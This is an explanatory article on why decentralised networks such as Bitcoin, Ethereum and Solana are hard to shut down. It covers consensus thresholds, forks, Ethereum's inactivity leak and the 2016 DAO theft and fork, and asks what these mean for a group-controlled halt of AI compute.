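# Networks designed to be unstoppable, how some were overridden, and what this means for halting AI compute

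## What makes a network hard to shut down, and what counts as overriding it?

A peer-to-peer network is a group of computers that exchange data directly instead of through a central server. Examples include file-sharing systems such as BitTorrent and blockchains such as Bitcoin and Ethereum, which keep a shared record of who owns which coins. The anonymity network Tor passes its traffic through machines run by volunteers. The designers of these systems wanted to prevent any single company, court or government from switching them off. Even so, people have halted some of them, edited the records of others and knocked a few offline. That history is relevant to whether AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, could be designed so that no single party can seize it but a group can still halt it.

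### Removing the points of attack

An ordinary web service runs on a server that its administrator controls completely. Szabo, who designed a forerunner of Bitcoin, writes in his essay *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability* that the administrator can read, change, delete or block anything on the machine. A court that can give the administrator orders therefore controls the service, and so does a hacker who steals the password. Napster, the early music-sharing service, had this weakness because a company ran its central index.

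A network without a central server has no administrator. Each node (a computer that runs the network's software and exchanges data with the others) connects to several more, and many nodes on a blockchain hold the full record, so a raid on one building destroys only one copy. If the network is also permissionless, meaning that anyone may join without approval, newcomers can replace machines that police seize. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2024) describe the legal consequence, which is that no single operator has the power to stop the code from running.

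A thousand nodes are not necessarily a thousand independent obstacles to shutting a network down, because one cause can disable many of them at once, and the number of nodes is little help in judging that risk. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, uses the engineering term "common mode failure" for faults that strike every copy at once. His examples in *Proof of Stake* include a bug in software that all the nodes share, a government that seizes mining farms when 70% of miners are in its country, and a dominant hardware maker that builds in a secret off switch under pressure.

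Buterin also separates three things that people lump together as "decentralisation": how many computers a system has, how many people or organisations control them, and whether the system would still work if someone cut it in half. BitTorrent would still work, because two groups of users can go on swapping files without any contact between them. A blockchain would not, because its purpose is to keep one agreed record, and the two halves could end up with conflicting records of who owns a coin. A serious dispute on a blockchain therefore ends with one side giving way or with two separate blockchains.

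### How a blockchain adds a block

The procedure by which nodes agree on the record is called consensus. Bitcoin does it by mining, in roughly these steps:

1. A user signs a payment with a private key, a secret number that proves control of the coins, and sends it to some nodes, which pass it on.
2. A miner gathers waiting payments into a block and adds a fingerprint, or hash, of the previous block.
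3. The miner changes a spare number in the block over and over until the new block's own hash falls below a target. No shortcut is known. In one demonstration an old computer needed 10,730,896 guesses, and 54 seconds, to find a hash that began with six zeros.
4. The miner sends out the finished block. Other nodes check the hash with a single calculation, check every payment, and discard the block if anything in it breaks the rules.
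5. Miners start work on the next block. If two valid blocks appear at the same moment, nodes follow whichever chain ends up with more work behind it.

Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of mining every 2,016 blocks so that a new block arrives about every ten minutes. Each block contains the hash of the one before, so changing an old payment invalidates every later block. Someone who wanted to change a payment from last week would have to redo a week of the network's work and then overtake the other miners, who would still be adding blocks.

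Staking replaces the guessing race with a deposit. Validators lock up coins, and the software picks one at random to propose the next block. The odds are proportional to the deposit, so a validator with 42% of the locked coins gets about 42% of the turns. In many such systems, the other validators then vote on the block before it counts as settled. Some smaller or private networks skip the deposit and appoint their validators.

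Under either method, block producers choose which payments go into each block. They cannot spend someone else's coins, because ordinary nodes would reject a block containing a payment without the owner's signature.

### How the rules change

A change to the rules starts with the developers who write the software that does this checking. About five developers reportedly maintain the main Bitcoin program, according to *Governance of Permissionless Blockchain Networks*, a Federal Reserve staff note by Seira, Allen and colleagues (2024). Ethereum has several rival programs written by separate teams. Anyone can propose a change to Ethereum, and developers debate it on public calls. If they accept it, every team builds a new version that takes effect at a time set in advance, according to *Ethereum core governance explained*.

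Publishing the new version changes nothing until node operators install it, miners or validators produce blocks under it, and users and exchanges treat the resulting chain as the real one. Each of these groups can refuse. The ethereum.org guide *Introduction to Ethereum governance* says no group can force the others, because developers can decline to write the change, operators can decline to run it, and users can go elsewhere. EEA's *How Ethereum changes* (2026), a guide for institutions, likewise finds no board that approves upgrades. In mining networks, there is often no visible moment of decision. Barry observes in *From passive upgrades to active governance on Stellar* that the network changes as operators upgrade.

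How much agreement a change needs depends on whether it tightens or loosens the rules. For example, a hypothetical blockchain's software might allow at most 100 payments in a block.

If the developers lower the limit to 50, the change is a soft fork. The old software still accepts a block with 50 payments, so people who never upgraded notice nothing. If a miner who has not upgraded produces a block with 80 payments, upgraded nodes reject it. As long as upgraded miners have most of the computing power, their chain grows faster and the old nodes follow it too.

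Now suppose the developers raise the limit to 200, which is a hard fork. Every old node rejects the first block with 150 payments. If some miners stay with the old nodes, those nodes continue from the block before it, creating two chains with a common past. Someone who had ten coins before the split now has ten on each chain, and exchanges must decide which chain's coin trades under the old name. Szabo counts that decision as a source of influence.

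Todd writes in *Soft forks are safer than hard forks* that soft forks add rules and hard forks remove them. A majority of miners can impose a soft fork on people who take no action. A hard fork gives operators what Seira and colleagues call an update-or-leave choice, and if enough of them decline to update, the old chain may remain the main one. Bitcoin's developers have mostly kept to backward-compatible changes, while Ethereum's have used hard forks repeatedly, including the one in September 2022 that replaced mining with staking.

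In a few networks, including Tezos, coin holders vote on changes and the software automatically installs winning proposals. Buterin points out that this shifts the burden of acting onto those who object. When people must install a change by hand, they can keep the old rules by doing nothing, but when the change is automatic, a minority that objects has to organise a hard fork to escape it. Even Ethereum had one built-in vote of this sort when it still used mining. Around the end of 2017, miners used it to raise the limit on activity per block from 6.7 million units to 8 million, apparently without discussing it with the core developers.

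### What counts as an override

An override here means a deliberate act that stops a network or changes its record, contrary to what its ordinary rules would have produced. Most rule changes are just maintenance. Even the switch to staking, a huge change, was not an override, because it left everyone's coins where they were. An unintended crash is not an override either, though the decision about how to restart afterwards may be.

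| Kind | What happens | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | All activity stops | Enough validators acting together; on a mined chain, nearly all the miners, since any who carry on keep adding blocks |
| Freeze | Chosen accounts can no longer pay anyone | A majority of miners or validators who leave those payments out and reject blocks that contain them |
| Rollback | Confirmed history disappears and the chain resumes from an earlier block | Miners with most of the computing power, or node operators who agree to restart from an older block |
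| Seizure of funds | Coins change hands without the holder's consent | Operators and users who adopt a hard fork; outside the network, anyone who obtains the private key |
| Blocking from outside | People in some place cannot reach the network | Internet providers and the governments that give them orders |
| Technical disruption | The network slows down, splits or crashes | Anyone who finds a suitable bug or can flood the nodes with traffic |

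The invented blockchain helps show why some of these are easier than others. A freeze can go through as a soft fork because "No block may include a payment from account X" only adds a restriction. Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) noted that a majority of Bitcoin's miners already had this ability but had not used it. "Account X's coins now belong to account Y" is harder and takes a hard fork, because nodes must accept a transfer that X never signed, which old software will always reject.

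A rollback may not need a new rule, because existing software follows the chain with the most work, and miners with a majority of the computing power can build a different chain that has more. Ethereum's response to the theft from The DAO, an investment fund run by code, is better described as a seizure of funds, because the fork moved the stolen coins to a new contract, though *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail* (Morris, 2016) calls it a "full rollback".

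Seizing funds with a private key overrides the owner but leaves the network's rules intact. If police find the key in a suspect's flat and use it, every node receives a properly signed payment and processes it as usual.

The methods in the last two rows of the table need no consent from anyone inside the network. COALA and Blockchain Research Institute's *Governance of Blockchain Systems* (2018) includes internet providers and China's Great Firewall among those with influence over blockchains. Internet blocking usually works within a territory, and the network continues elsewhere.

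### Two aims that pull apart

People want a shared system to resist capture, in which one party gains control of the system, or of the power to override it, against the will of the others. They also want a group to be able to stop the system when something goes badly wrong. These goals conflict because both depend on how easily participants can act together. If a handful of people can agree on a halt within the hour, a thief or a government needs to bribe or threaten only those few. Requiring agreement from thousands of strangers on several continents makes capture very difficult, but it makes a halt very difficult too.

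People praised Ethereum's community for preparing and activating a hard fork within six days to counter a flood of junk traffic, but the same ability to coordinate would let miners gang up on everyone else. Buterin calls this a "fundamental paradox". He jokingly suggests that collusion may only be "coordination that we don't like", but the problem is serious because software cannot tell the two apart. Szabo adds that miners who use a majority to rewrite the chain may call it "enlightened governance" rather than an attack.

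Buterin sees three possible responses. Designers can build systems that survive hostile coordination, for example by making validators forfeit large deposits. He thinks this is not enough by itself, because a death threat outweighs a $50 million deposit held by one person. If ten people share the deposit, the attacker must threaten all ten at once. Designers can also look for a level of coordination that is high enough to repair the system but too low to attack it. That is hard to engineer, although he thought Bitcoin had reached something like this by accident, with developers who mostly spoke English and miners who mostly spoke Chinese. Finally, designers can try to make good coordination easier and bad coordination harder, through clear norms about what nobody may do and through contact between groups that might otherwise form a bloc. He regards this last approach as mainly a social problem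 and offers no formula for it.

### "Code is law" and the reply to it

Some participants hold that nobody should use these powers, however good the cause. Their slogan is "code is law", which the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig originally meant as a warning. Lessig argued in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, an essay of January 2000, that software and hardware regulate what people can do online much as statutes do. The early internet made it hard to tell who someone was or what they were sending, so governments had little control over it, and many people concluded that it would always be this way. Lessig thought no idea was more dangerous to liberty online. People write the code and can change it, and companies were already adding ways to identify users. The open question was whether the public would have a say in those choices or leave them to the programmers.

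On blockchains, the phrase came to mean nearly the opposite. As Morris reported, opponents of the 2016 Ethereum fork held that any forced change to the record, even one that undid a crime or corrected a mistake, broke the principle that made a blockchain worth having. They also distrusted the people asking for the change, some of whom had money at stake. Those who refused the fork kept the old chain going as Ethereum Classic, and Ethereum Classic (2023) still guarantees that a transaction that follows the protocol's rules will execute, whatever its legal situation. This guarantee is narrower than the slogan because it covers only possession and control, and leaves rightful ownership to the law.

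In a cruder version, anything the code allows is legitimate. Other Internet's *Crypto's Three-Body Problem* finds this view widespread among users, though they seldom state it so bluntly. It cites the hacker of the trading platform Mango Markets, who called the exploit a "highly profitable trading strategy".

Szabo, who defends immutability, argues that a legal or accounting decision, such as reversing a payment, never justifies a hard fork. He says a court that wants the money back should either order the holder to send it or confiscate the keys. He would allow a fork only for rare and important bug fixes or design improvements that cannot be made another way. He grants that every blockchain therefore needs a "human governance layer", and that miners are partly trusted agents.

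Buterin starts from that human layer. He argues that each person's freedom to choose what software to run underlies every vote and rule, and is "always the ultimate deciding layer". If all Bitcoin users switched to a program that tracked some token on Ethereum, that token would be bitcoin. He also doubts that code can protect its own principles. Bitcoin's limit of 21 million coins looks easy to write into code, yet developers could leave it untouched and add a second, interchangeable coin with 21 million units of its own, and only people could recognise this as cheating. Vlad Zamfir, another Ethereum researcher, went further in practice. Devcon's *Vlad Zamfir*, a conference biography, credits him with contributing to the 2016 fork and to many arguments against immutability.

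Distinguishing between enforcing rules and making them clears up much of the dispute. Wall (2018), in *Notes from the Vault*, takes this distinction from the Oxford professor Vili Lehdonvirta. Code enforces the rules, but people make them, and Szabo and Buterin agree that people can remake them. They disagree about when that is justified. Buterin's thought experiment also takes for granted the hardest part, getting everyone to switch on the same morning. In practice fewer people may be enough, which is why Szabo says users do care who the most powerful miners are. He asks, "can somebody convince and coordinate the 51%?"

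## How many participants does it take to stop a network?

Szabo's question about the 51% fits Bitcoin, where redirecting the chain takes a majority of the computing power. Many newer blockchains stop entirely if the holders of 34% of the voting power switch off their machines, whereas Bitcoin keeps running on the machines that remain. The difference comes from what the software requires before it treats a new block as settled.

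### The one-third veto

Blockchains that settle blocks by voting borrow from older research on keeping copies of a database in agreement. Some of the machines holding the copies may crash, and others may have "Byzantine" faults, meaning they send false or contradictory messages. The standard result is that a system needs at least n = 3f + 1 validators to withstand f faulty ones of either kind, and that 2f + 1 of them, just over two thirds, must sign each block. With 100 validators of equal weight, f is 33 and a block needs 67 signatures.

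The threshold is 67 signatures because of two requirements. First, the network has to keep running if the 33 faulty validators go silent, so the software cannot require more signatures than the other 67 can provide. Second, the network must never approve two contradictory blocks. Any two groups of 67 drawn from the same 100 validators share at least 34 members, because 67 + 67 − 100 = 34. At most 33 of those are faulty, so at least one honest validator would have had to sign both blocks, and honest validators do not sign contradictory blocks. If the software required only 66 signatures, the overlap could shrink to 32 validators, all of whom could be faulty, and the guarantee would fail.

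Because a chain with 100 validators is designed to withstand 33 faulty ones, 34 can halt it by staying silent. The remaining 66 are too few to settle anything. *Accountable Liveness* (2025) notes that an attacker needs to crash only one node more than the design tolerates, while any other nodes under the attacker's control behave exactly like honest ones. A deliberate halt can therefore look much like an accidental outage, such as a power cut.

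If a system needs g of its n participants to agree before it continues, then n − g + 1 of them can stop it by withdrawing, since only g − 1 remain. The invented examples below also show how many dishonest participants could get two contradictory blocks approved. They would sign both blocks while delayed messages kept the honest participants evenly divided.

| Participants (n) | Must agree (g) | Can stop the system by silence (n − g + 1) | Can approve two contradictory blocks by signing both (2g − n) |
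|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 51 | 50 | 2 |
| 100 | 67 | 34 | 34 |
| 100 | 80 | 21 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 667 | 334 | 334 |

Raising g protects the record but makes the network easier to halt. Under a bare majority rule, 50 of 100 validators must go silent to stop the chain, but two dishonest validators could split it. A unanimity rule prevents splits but lets any single validator stop the chain. Under a two-thirds rule, stopping the chain and splitting it take the same number of validators. The same arithmetic applies to committees. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a council in which 9 of 12 members must sign an emergency action, so any four can block one.

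Designers can choose other thresholds. Solana, a large blockchain built for speed, switched to a new voting system on 21 October 2026. The system tolerates malicious validators with up to 20% of the stake, plus another 20% that is offline, according to Solana Foundation's *Alpenglow* (2026). Helius' *Alpenglow* explains that a block becomes final after one round of voting if 80% of the stake approves it, or after two rounds if 60% approves it in each. *Odontoceti* (2025), a paper on a related design, gives the underlying formula. To tolerate f malicious validators, a network needs 5f + 1 validators in total, and a block needs either 4f + 1 votes in one round or 3f + 1 votes in each of two rounds.

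With 101 equal validators, that means 81 votes or two rounds of 61. It now takes 41 silent validators to stop the chain, up from 34 under the older rule, but the design is guaranteed to withstand only 20 malicious ones, down from 33. *Minimmit* (2025) points out that the allowance for offline validators assumes malicious block proposers cannot send out certain kinds of conflicting proposal, and this assumption fails when message delays are unpredictable.

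Any such veto conflicts with the reason for building these networks. In *Permissionless Consensus*, the mathematician Andrew Lewis-Pye and the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden write that no "small cartel of entities" should be able to "turn it off". Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) also show that honest participants must control more than two thirds of a voting chain's stake if messages can be badly delayed. A cartel with a third of the stake can therefore stop the chain, and the designers' only defence is to keep the stake widely spread.

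### Mining with whoever remains

Bitcoin keeps no list of miners and doesn't count their signatures, so a block's validity doesn't depend on how many miners were competing to find it. If 90% of the computing power disappeared overnight, the remaining 10% would find a block about every 100 minutes instead of every ten. The next difficulty adjustment could be as many as 2,016 blocks away, which would take 140 days at that pace. Payments would be much slower in the meantime, but the chain would keep growing as long as any miner remained.

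A hostile majority of miners could stop payments without stopping the blocks. They would publish only empty blocks and ignore everyone else's, and because their chain would accumulate the most work, no payment would get through. *Ebb-and-Flow Protocols* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2020) states that avoiding this requires adversaries to hold less than half of the computing power that is online. A mass departure therefore makes a mined chain easier to capture long before it causes a halt. If 90% of the computing power left, someone could take over with just above 5% of the original amount.

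### Why no design can have both properties

Bitcoin's persistence is hard to combine with the firm guarantees of voting because a validator cannot tell why others have gone silent. If it has received nothing from 40% of the others for an hour, they may have shut down for good, or they may be running normally on the far side of a broken cable and receiving nothing from its side. The validator's software gets exactly the same messages in both situations, so it has to respond the same way in both.

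Carrying on without the missing 40% is the right choice if those machines have shut down. But if the cable has broken, the machines on the other side carry on too, and someone can spend the same coin once on each side. Waiting prevents this fraud, but if the missing machines are gone for good, the chain will wait forever.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2020) turned this reasoning into a proof in *Resource Pools and the CAP Theorem*. They call a protocol "adaptive" if it keeps confirming blocks without knowing how much computing power or stake is taking part. A protocol has "finality" if people can rely on confirmed blocks even through a network failure of unlimited length. They showed that no protocol can have both properties. Bitcoin is adaptive. Algorand, a blockchain on which randomly chosen committees sign each block, has finality, and it stops if too few committee members sign. The CAP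 theorem in the title is an earlier result that a web service cannot guarantee both consistent answers and constant availability when its network may split.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) prove that agreement is impossible if participants may leave without notice and messages may be late, even if every participant follows the rules. Agreement becomes possible if the protocol has a current list of stakeholders and can assume that every honest stakeholder is online and that dishonest ones hold less than a third of the stake. Relying on honest stakeholders to be online makes finality possible, but it also means that absentees can halt the chain.

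### Ethereum keeps two records

Neu and colleagues proposed to work within the theorem's limits by keeping two records and letting each user decide which to trust. The longer "available" record grows with whichever participants are online. The "finalised" record is the same chain up to the last block that a two-thirds vote has settled. A café might accept a payment as soon as it appears in the available record, while an exchange might wait for finality before crediting a large deposit. The finalised record falls behind during an outage and catches up afterwards, which is why the design is called "ebb-and-flow".

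The finalised record stays free of contradictions if fewer than a third of all validators are dishonest, whatever happens to the network. The available record keeps growing safely as long as most online validators are honest and messages arrive on time.

Ethereum's current system belongs to this family, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of work on faster finality. One validator can propose a block in each 12-second slot, and 32 slots make up a 6.4-minute epoch. Validators vote on which branch to extend and on checkpoints, which become final when validators with two thirds of the stake vote for them. If validators with more than a third of the stake go offline, the network keeps producing blocks but can't finalize them.

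This happened on 12 May 2023, when there were bugs in Prysm and Teku, two of the rival programs that validators run. Participation fell to 30.7% in one epoch, and nine epochs, nearly an hour, passed without finality, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU*. More than 90% of the day's slots still received a block, and payments went through as usual, according to Zanolini's *Why Ethereum Needs a Dynamically Available Protocol*. Zanolini, who is helping to design Ethereum's next consensus system, contrasts this with Solana's five-hour halt in February 2024, when users of its lending and trading services could not adjust their positions.

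### What happens if 40% go offline

The operators fixed the 2023 bugs quickly. For cases where the missing validators never return, Ethereum has an "inactivity leak", an emergency rule that shrinks the stakes of absent validators until the others hold two thirds of what is left. The idea dates from *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (2017), the paper that introduced Ethereum's checkpoint voting. The current constants appear in eth2book's *Inactivity leak*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's technical guide to Ethereum. If validators with 40% of the stake went offline together and stayed offline, events would run roughly as follows:

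1. About 40% of slots go empty, so blocks arrive every 20 seconds on average, where they normally arrive every 12. Only 60% of the stake is voting, so finality stops at once.
2. After four epochs without finality, or about 26 minutes, the leak begins. Each absent validator has an inactivity score, which rises by 4 every epoch. Validators who are still voting earn nothing for their votes during the leak, so that nobody can profit by knocking rivals offline.
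3. In every epoch the software destroys part of each absent validator's stake. The amount is the score times the stake, divided by 4 × 16,777,216. Because the score keeps climbing, the total loss grows roughly with the square of the time. It is about 0.15% after one day and 7% after a week.
4. The absent stake has to fall from 40 units to 30, because 60 is two thirds of 90. In other words, each absent validator must lose a quarter of its stake.
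5. Finality resumes. Validators who are still offline go on losing stake for another four or five days while their scores fall back to zero. The designers wanted this overshoot, because a network sitting exactly at two thirds could lose finality again whenever a few machines dropped out.

The recovery date can be calculated from a formula in Edgington's chapter. If the stake shrank smoothly, the fraction left after t epochs would be e^(−t²/2α), where α is 16,777,216. Setting this equal to 0.75 gives t ≈ 3,107 epochs, or just under 14 days. The real software reduces the stake in steps, so recovery comes slightly sooner. By the same formula, recovery takes about a week if 35% go offline and about three weeks if half do.

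Validators had 43.8 million ether at stake at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). The absent 40% would hold about 17.5 million of that and would lose about 4.4 million by the time finality returned. At that cost, a group could suspend finality for a couple of weeks by going offline, but it would never stop the blocks. By comparison, penalties for the hour in May 2023 came to an estimated 28 ether across the network, and Blockworks put the loss at about $0.27 per validator.

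Ethereum also expels validators whose stake falls to about half of the usual 32 ether, but this does little to restore finality. Sigma Prime's *Inactivity leak under MaxEB (EIP-7251)* simulated half of all validators going offline. Expelled validators have to leave through a queue that would take months to clear, so nearly all of the recovery comes from the offline validators' shrinking stakes.

The leak can leave Ethereum with two finalised records that contradict each other, which the two-thirds rule was meant to prevent. If a broken network separates 60% of the stake from the other 40%, the software on each side treats the other side as absent and shrinks its stake. The larger side regains finality after about two weeks and the smaller side, by the same formula, after about four, although nobody has broken a rule. Edgington's chapter presents conflicting records as a reasonable outcome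 for any problem that people cannot fix within a few weeks. *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS* (2024) describes ways malicious validators could speed up the finalisation of two conflicting branches.

The n − g + 1 rule also covers only participants who go silent, and active sabotage can take fewer people. Neu and colleagues found an attack on the design that Ethereum's developers were considering in 2020. A few malicious validators hold back their votes and release them to selected validators at chosen moments, which keeps the honest validators evenly divided between two branches so that neither reaches two thirds. In a very large network, any fixed share of malicious validators, however small, would be enough if they could also control the timing of messages. Zanolini writes that later patches have not fully fixed the problem, although the system works well in practice.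 His proposed replacement would have about 256 randomly chosen validators produce each block, while the full set finalises blocks separately. In October 2026, Ethereum developers were also considering a draft rule change to separate block production from finalisation, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Draft Seeks Faster Finality With Separate Consensus Mechanisms* (2026).

### Voting to stop and declining to renew

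So far, participants have stopped a network by leaving it. A system can also be built with a brake controlled by a group, which may be separate from the people who run the machines. The system can run until enough members vote to stop it, or it can run on a permission that expires unless enough members renew it. In the second design, the system stops if the members do nothing. Suppose the group has ten members and any decision takes seven votes.

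| | Runs until the group votes to stop | Stops unless the group renews |
|---|---|---|
| Seven members acting together can | stop it | keep it running |
| Four members can, by doing nothing | keep it running | stop it |
| If four members lose their keys | nobody can stop it | it stops |
| An attacker who wants it to keep running must | silence four members | win over seven |
| An attacker who wants it to stop must | win over seven members | silence four |

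An accidental stop is expensive for a payment network, which favours the first option, but for a machine that might become dangerous, being unable to stop it would be worse, which favours the second. Renewal also delays a stop, because a group that declines to sign has to wait for the existing permission to run out. A shorter permission allows a faster stop but leaves less time to replace a lost key or repair a broken connection before the system goes down by accident.

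Voting blockchains already rely on renewal on a tiny scale, since each block needs fresh signatures from two thirds of the stake. Tor does too, because its nine directory authorities must keep signing new lists of relays. One proposal for AI chips would have a group sign a new permission each week for the chips to run.

Some expiring permissions, however, don't give any group control. Since October 2026 each Solana validator has had to pay 0.8 SOL (Solana's coin) per epoch, and a validator that cannot pay does not vote or produce blocks in the next epoch. Each validator renews its own permission by keeping enough money in an account, so nobody else can withhold that permission.

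Ethereum's leak works against a group that tries to stop the system by going silent. The longer its members stay away, the less their votes count, until the others can proceed without them. If a renewal scheme reduced the votes of silent members this way, it would treat a refusal to renew as absence, and members would eventually be unable to force a halt by refusing.

### Counting the people who actually decide

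All of these calculations treat participants as independent. Suppose a voting chain has 1,000 equal validators and halts if 334 of them stop voting. If one firm runs 200 validators and two others run 70 each, those three firms can halt the chain. If 400 of the validators rent space from the same hosting company, that company can halt the chain alone, and a court with authority over the company can order it to.

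In the third quarter of 2026, about 20 validator identities held more than a third of the stake on Solana, according to Fidelity researchers cited in EconoTimes' *Solana Avoids Major Outage as Validator Stake Remains Concentrated* (2026). A third is enough to block finality. The number of operators may be lower than 20, since one operator can have several identities. About 29% of the stake sat behind a single internet routing network. On 12 August, a routing failure cut off about 90 validators for 33 minutes, and the affected stake was about 4.5 percentage points short of a third.

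Those figures date from before the October switch. Validators holding about 40% of the stake would now have to go offline to stop the chain, so 20 identities with just over a third could no longer do it that way. Concentration matters more for malicious behaviour, which the new design is meant to withstand from only 20% of the stake. Kniep, Sliwinski and Wattenhofer wrote in the forum discussion of the new system, *SIMD-0326*, that perhaps 100 independent validators with similar stakes would be best for security. They preferred more geographic diversity to more validators, and said that 5,000 validators close together would not make the system more secure.

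Shared software can reduce the count further. In May 2023, more than half of Ethereum's validators ran Prysm or Teku, so bugs in those two programs had an effect that would otherwise have required the owners of a third of the stake. The remaining validators ran other programs and kept producing blocks. Solana had less variety when it switched, because validators had to run versions of a single program, Agave. Of the 654 validators, 446 signed the first block under the new rules, and a serious enough bug in their shared code could have stopped them all.

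## Why did Ethereum reverse the DAO theft in 2016, and why has it refused later rescues?

Consensus software sets the thresholds for adding blocks to a network, but not how many people must agree before the network takes coins back from a thief. Ethereum's developers, miners and users had to decide that themselves in June and July 2016, when the network was less than a year old. They have rejected every large rescue since, including one that needed only a simple repair.

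### The fund and the bug

The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation") was a venture capital fund without managers. It was a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that holds money and runs when someone sends it a message. Investors paid in ether, Ethereum's coin, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. According to *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (Morris, 2016), the DAO raised more than $150 million in May 2016, and its backers intended it as a showcase for Ethereum.

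Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, recalls that an investor who wanted to leave had to create a "child DAO", a smaller copy of the fund, and then go through several waiting periods and rounds of voting. Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell University, saw this as a warning sign. In late May he and two colleagues published a call for people to stop using The DAO. When the theft happened three weeks later, the slow exit process kept the stolen money within reach.

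Sirer compares the bug to a cash machine that hands over the money before it updates the customer's balance. Suppose an attacker held tokens worth 100 ether:

1. The attacker asked to split off into a child DAO. The DAO's program looked up the attacker's share and found 100 ether.
2. The program sent 100 ether to the child DAO.
3. Before the program reduced the attacker's balance, it triggered code that the attacker had written.
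4. The attacker's code asked for the same split again. The recorded share was still 100 ether, so the program sent another 100.

The attacker could repeat this many times within a single transaction. Programmers knew about this kind of mistake, which Sirer's colleague Andrew Miller had warned about in August 2014. On 12 June 2016, Stephan Tual, one of The DAO's creators, wrote that a similar bug in another project did not put The DAO's funds at risk. The security company WithSecure (2016) reports that the developers were still putting off a fix when the attack began on 17 June.

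Within a few hours the attacker had moved 3.6 million ether, about a third of the fund and about 4.4% of all the ether in existence. Reported values ranged from $40 million to more than $60 million, partly because the price of ether was changing.

The attacker could not yet spend the stolen ether. It was in a child DAO, and nobody could withdraw from it during its creation period of about 27 days, as Buterin explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016), posted on the day of the theft. That gave everyone else until 14 July to respond. A group of friendly hackers then used the same bug to drain the rest of The DAO, worth around $100 million before the theft, into a "Whitehat DAO". By late June, nearly all of the fund's ether was sitting unmoved in a small set of known accounts.

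### The freeze that miners abandoned

Buterin's post also described a proposed soft fork that would freeze the money. Miners would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. The fork would not alter the existing record, and was meant to stop the thief from withdrawing while people argued about what to do next.

Developers let miners vote on the freeze through Ethereum's limit on activity per block, which miners could already nudge up or down with each block they produced. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) described how the vote would work in a new version of Geth, a leading Ethereum program. Miners who wanted the freeze would start the program with an extra setting that pushed the limit down towards 3.14 million. Everyone else would hold it at around 4.7 million. If the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, due around 30 June, every miner running the new version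 would enforce the freeze, including those who had voted against it. Miners who did not update counted as opponents.

The freeze would have blocked every child DAO, including those of investors who had left honestly, though Szilágyi said a later patch would exempt them. The freeze still had strong support and looked likely to pass.

Two days before the deadline, Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Sirer showed on the blog Hacking, Distributed (2016) that the freeze would let anyone clog Ethereum almost for free. The sender of an Ethereum transaction normally pays for each step of computation, even if the transaction fails halfway through, which protects miners from pointless work. Under the freeze, however, a miner who found that a transaction touched the thief's account would have to leave it out of the block, and the sender would pay nothing for the computation the miner had already done.

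An attacker could therefore write a program that performed a million useless calculations and touched the thief's account only at the end. Miners would do all the work, discover the forbidden step, throw the transaction away and collect no fee. The attacker could promise an enormous fee so that miners would pick this transaction first. With enough such transactions, Ethereum's new blocks would be mostly empty. This would not help the thief steal more, but someone who had bet on a fall in the price of ether could profit from the disruption.

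Miners could not easily screen these transactions out, because a program can disguise the address it will contact, and no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do without running it. Having ordinary nodes run the programs first would not have worked reliably either, because an attacker could write a program that avoided the thief's account at one block number and touched it at the next. Banning any address that had sent a bad transaction would have raised the attacker's costs slightly, by forcing them to pay to create new addresses.

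The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind much of Ethereum's development, confirmed the problem the same day. *Security Alert* (Lange, 2016) rated both its likelihood and severity as high and suggested that miners vote against the freeze until someone found a better solution. Miners reversed their votes within hours, and the developers withdrew the release, according to a follow-up post on Hacking Distributed. Ether's price fell about 10% after the announcement, cutting the total value of all ether by roughly $100 million.

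The flaw made it hard to freeze a smart contract quickly by soft fork, which was what Ethereum needed in June 2016, but it did not rule out freezes in general. It applies to freezes that depend on what a program does when it runs. According to the follow-up post, miners can refuse transactions from a listed sender with little computation, since they can read the sender's address without running anything. A hard fork could also have closed the gap by adding a rule that charges for blocked transactions. The post therefore went too far in concluding that Ethereum "inherently resists censorship" even when a majority of miners want to censor. Buterin took a similar view, according to IBTimes UK's *Soft fork vulnerability means a mining oligopoly cannot engage in censorship*.

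### A coin vote sets the default

With the freeze gone, people had to choose between a hard fork and doing nothing. Hess, Keefer and Sirer estimated that investors would lose between 30% and 100% of their money if nobody acted. They called a hard fork technically the "cleanest, simplest, and most secure option" and left its ethics to others.

On 15 July the foundation published the plan. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote that "no decision is the right one" and that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make this one. But Geth's developers still had to choose what the new version would do by default. They left that choice to a vote on a website called Carbonvote, which weighted each vote by the amount of ether in the voter's account. They would count the votes at block 1,894,000, about a day after the announcement.

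Owners of 4,542,416 of the 82,054,716 ether in existence voted on the fork, a turnout of 5.5%, according to Wikipedia's article *Ethereum Classic*. About 3.96 million ether, or 87% of the votes, favoured the fork and about 578,000 opposed it. A quarter of the ether in favour came from one address, but the fork would have won about 84% without it, so a single rich voter did not decide the result. The low turnout is a more serious weakness, because owners of less than 5% of all ether actively supported the fork.

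In *Blockchain Governance Considerations* (Buterin, 2017), which puts the DAO turnout at 4.5%, Buterin lists reasons to distrust votes like this. Low turnout lets someone with a small share of the coins decide the outcome. Each voter also has so little influence that even a small bribe can be worth taking, and coin owners are only one of the groups that use the network. He still thinks coin votes are useful as one signal among several, alongside agreement among developers, votes by users and established norms, because nobody can fake millions of ether the way they can fake social media accounts.

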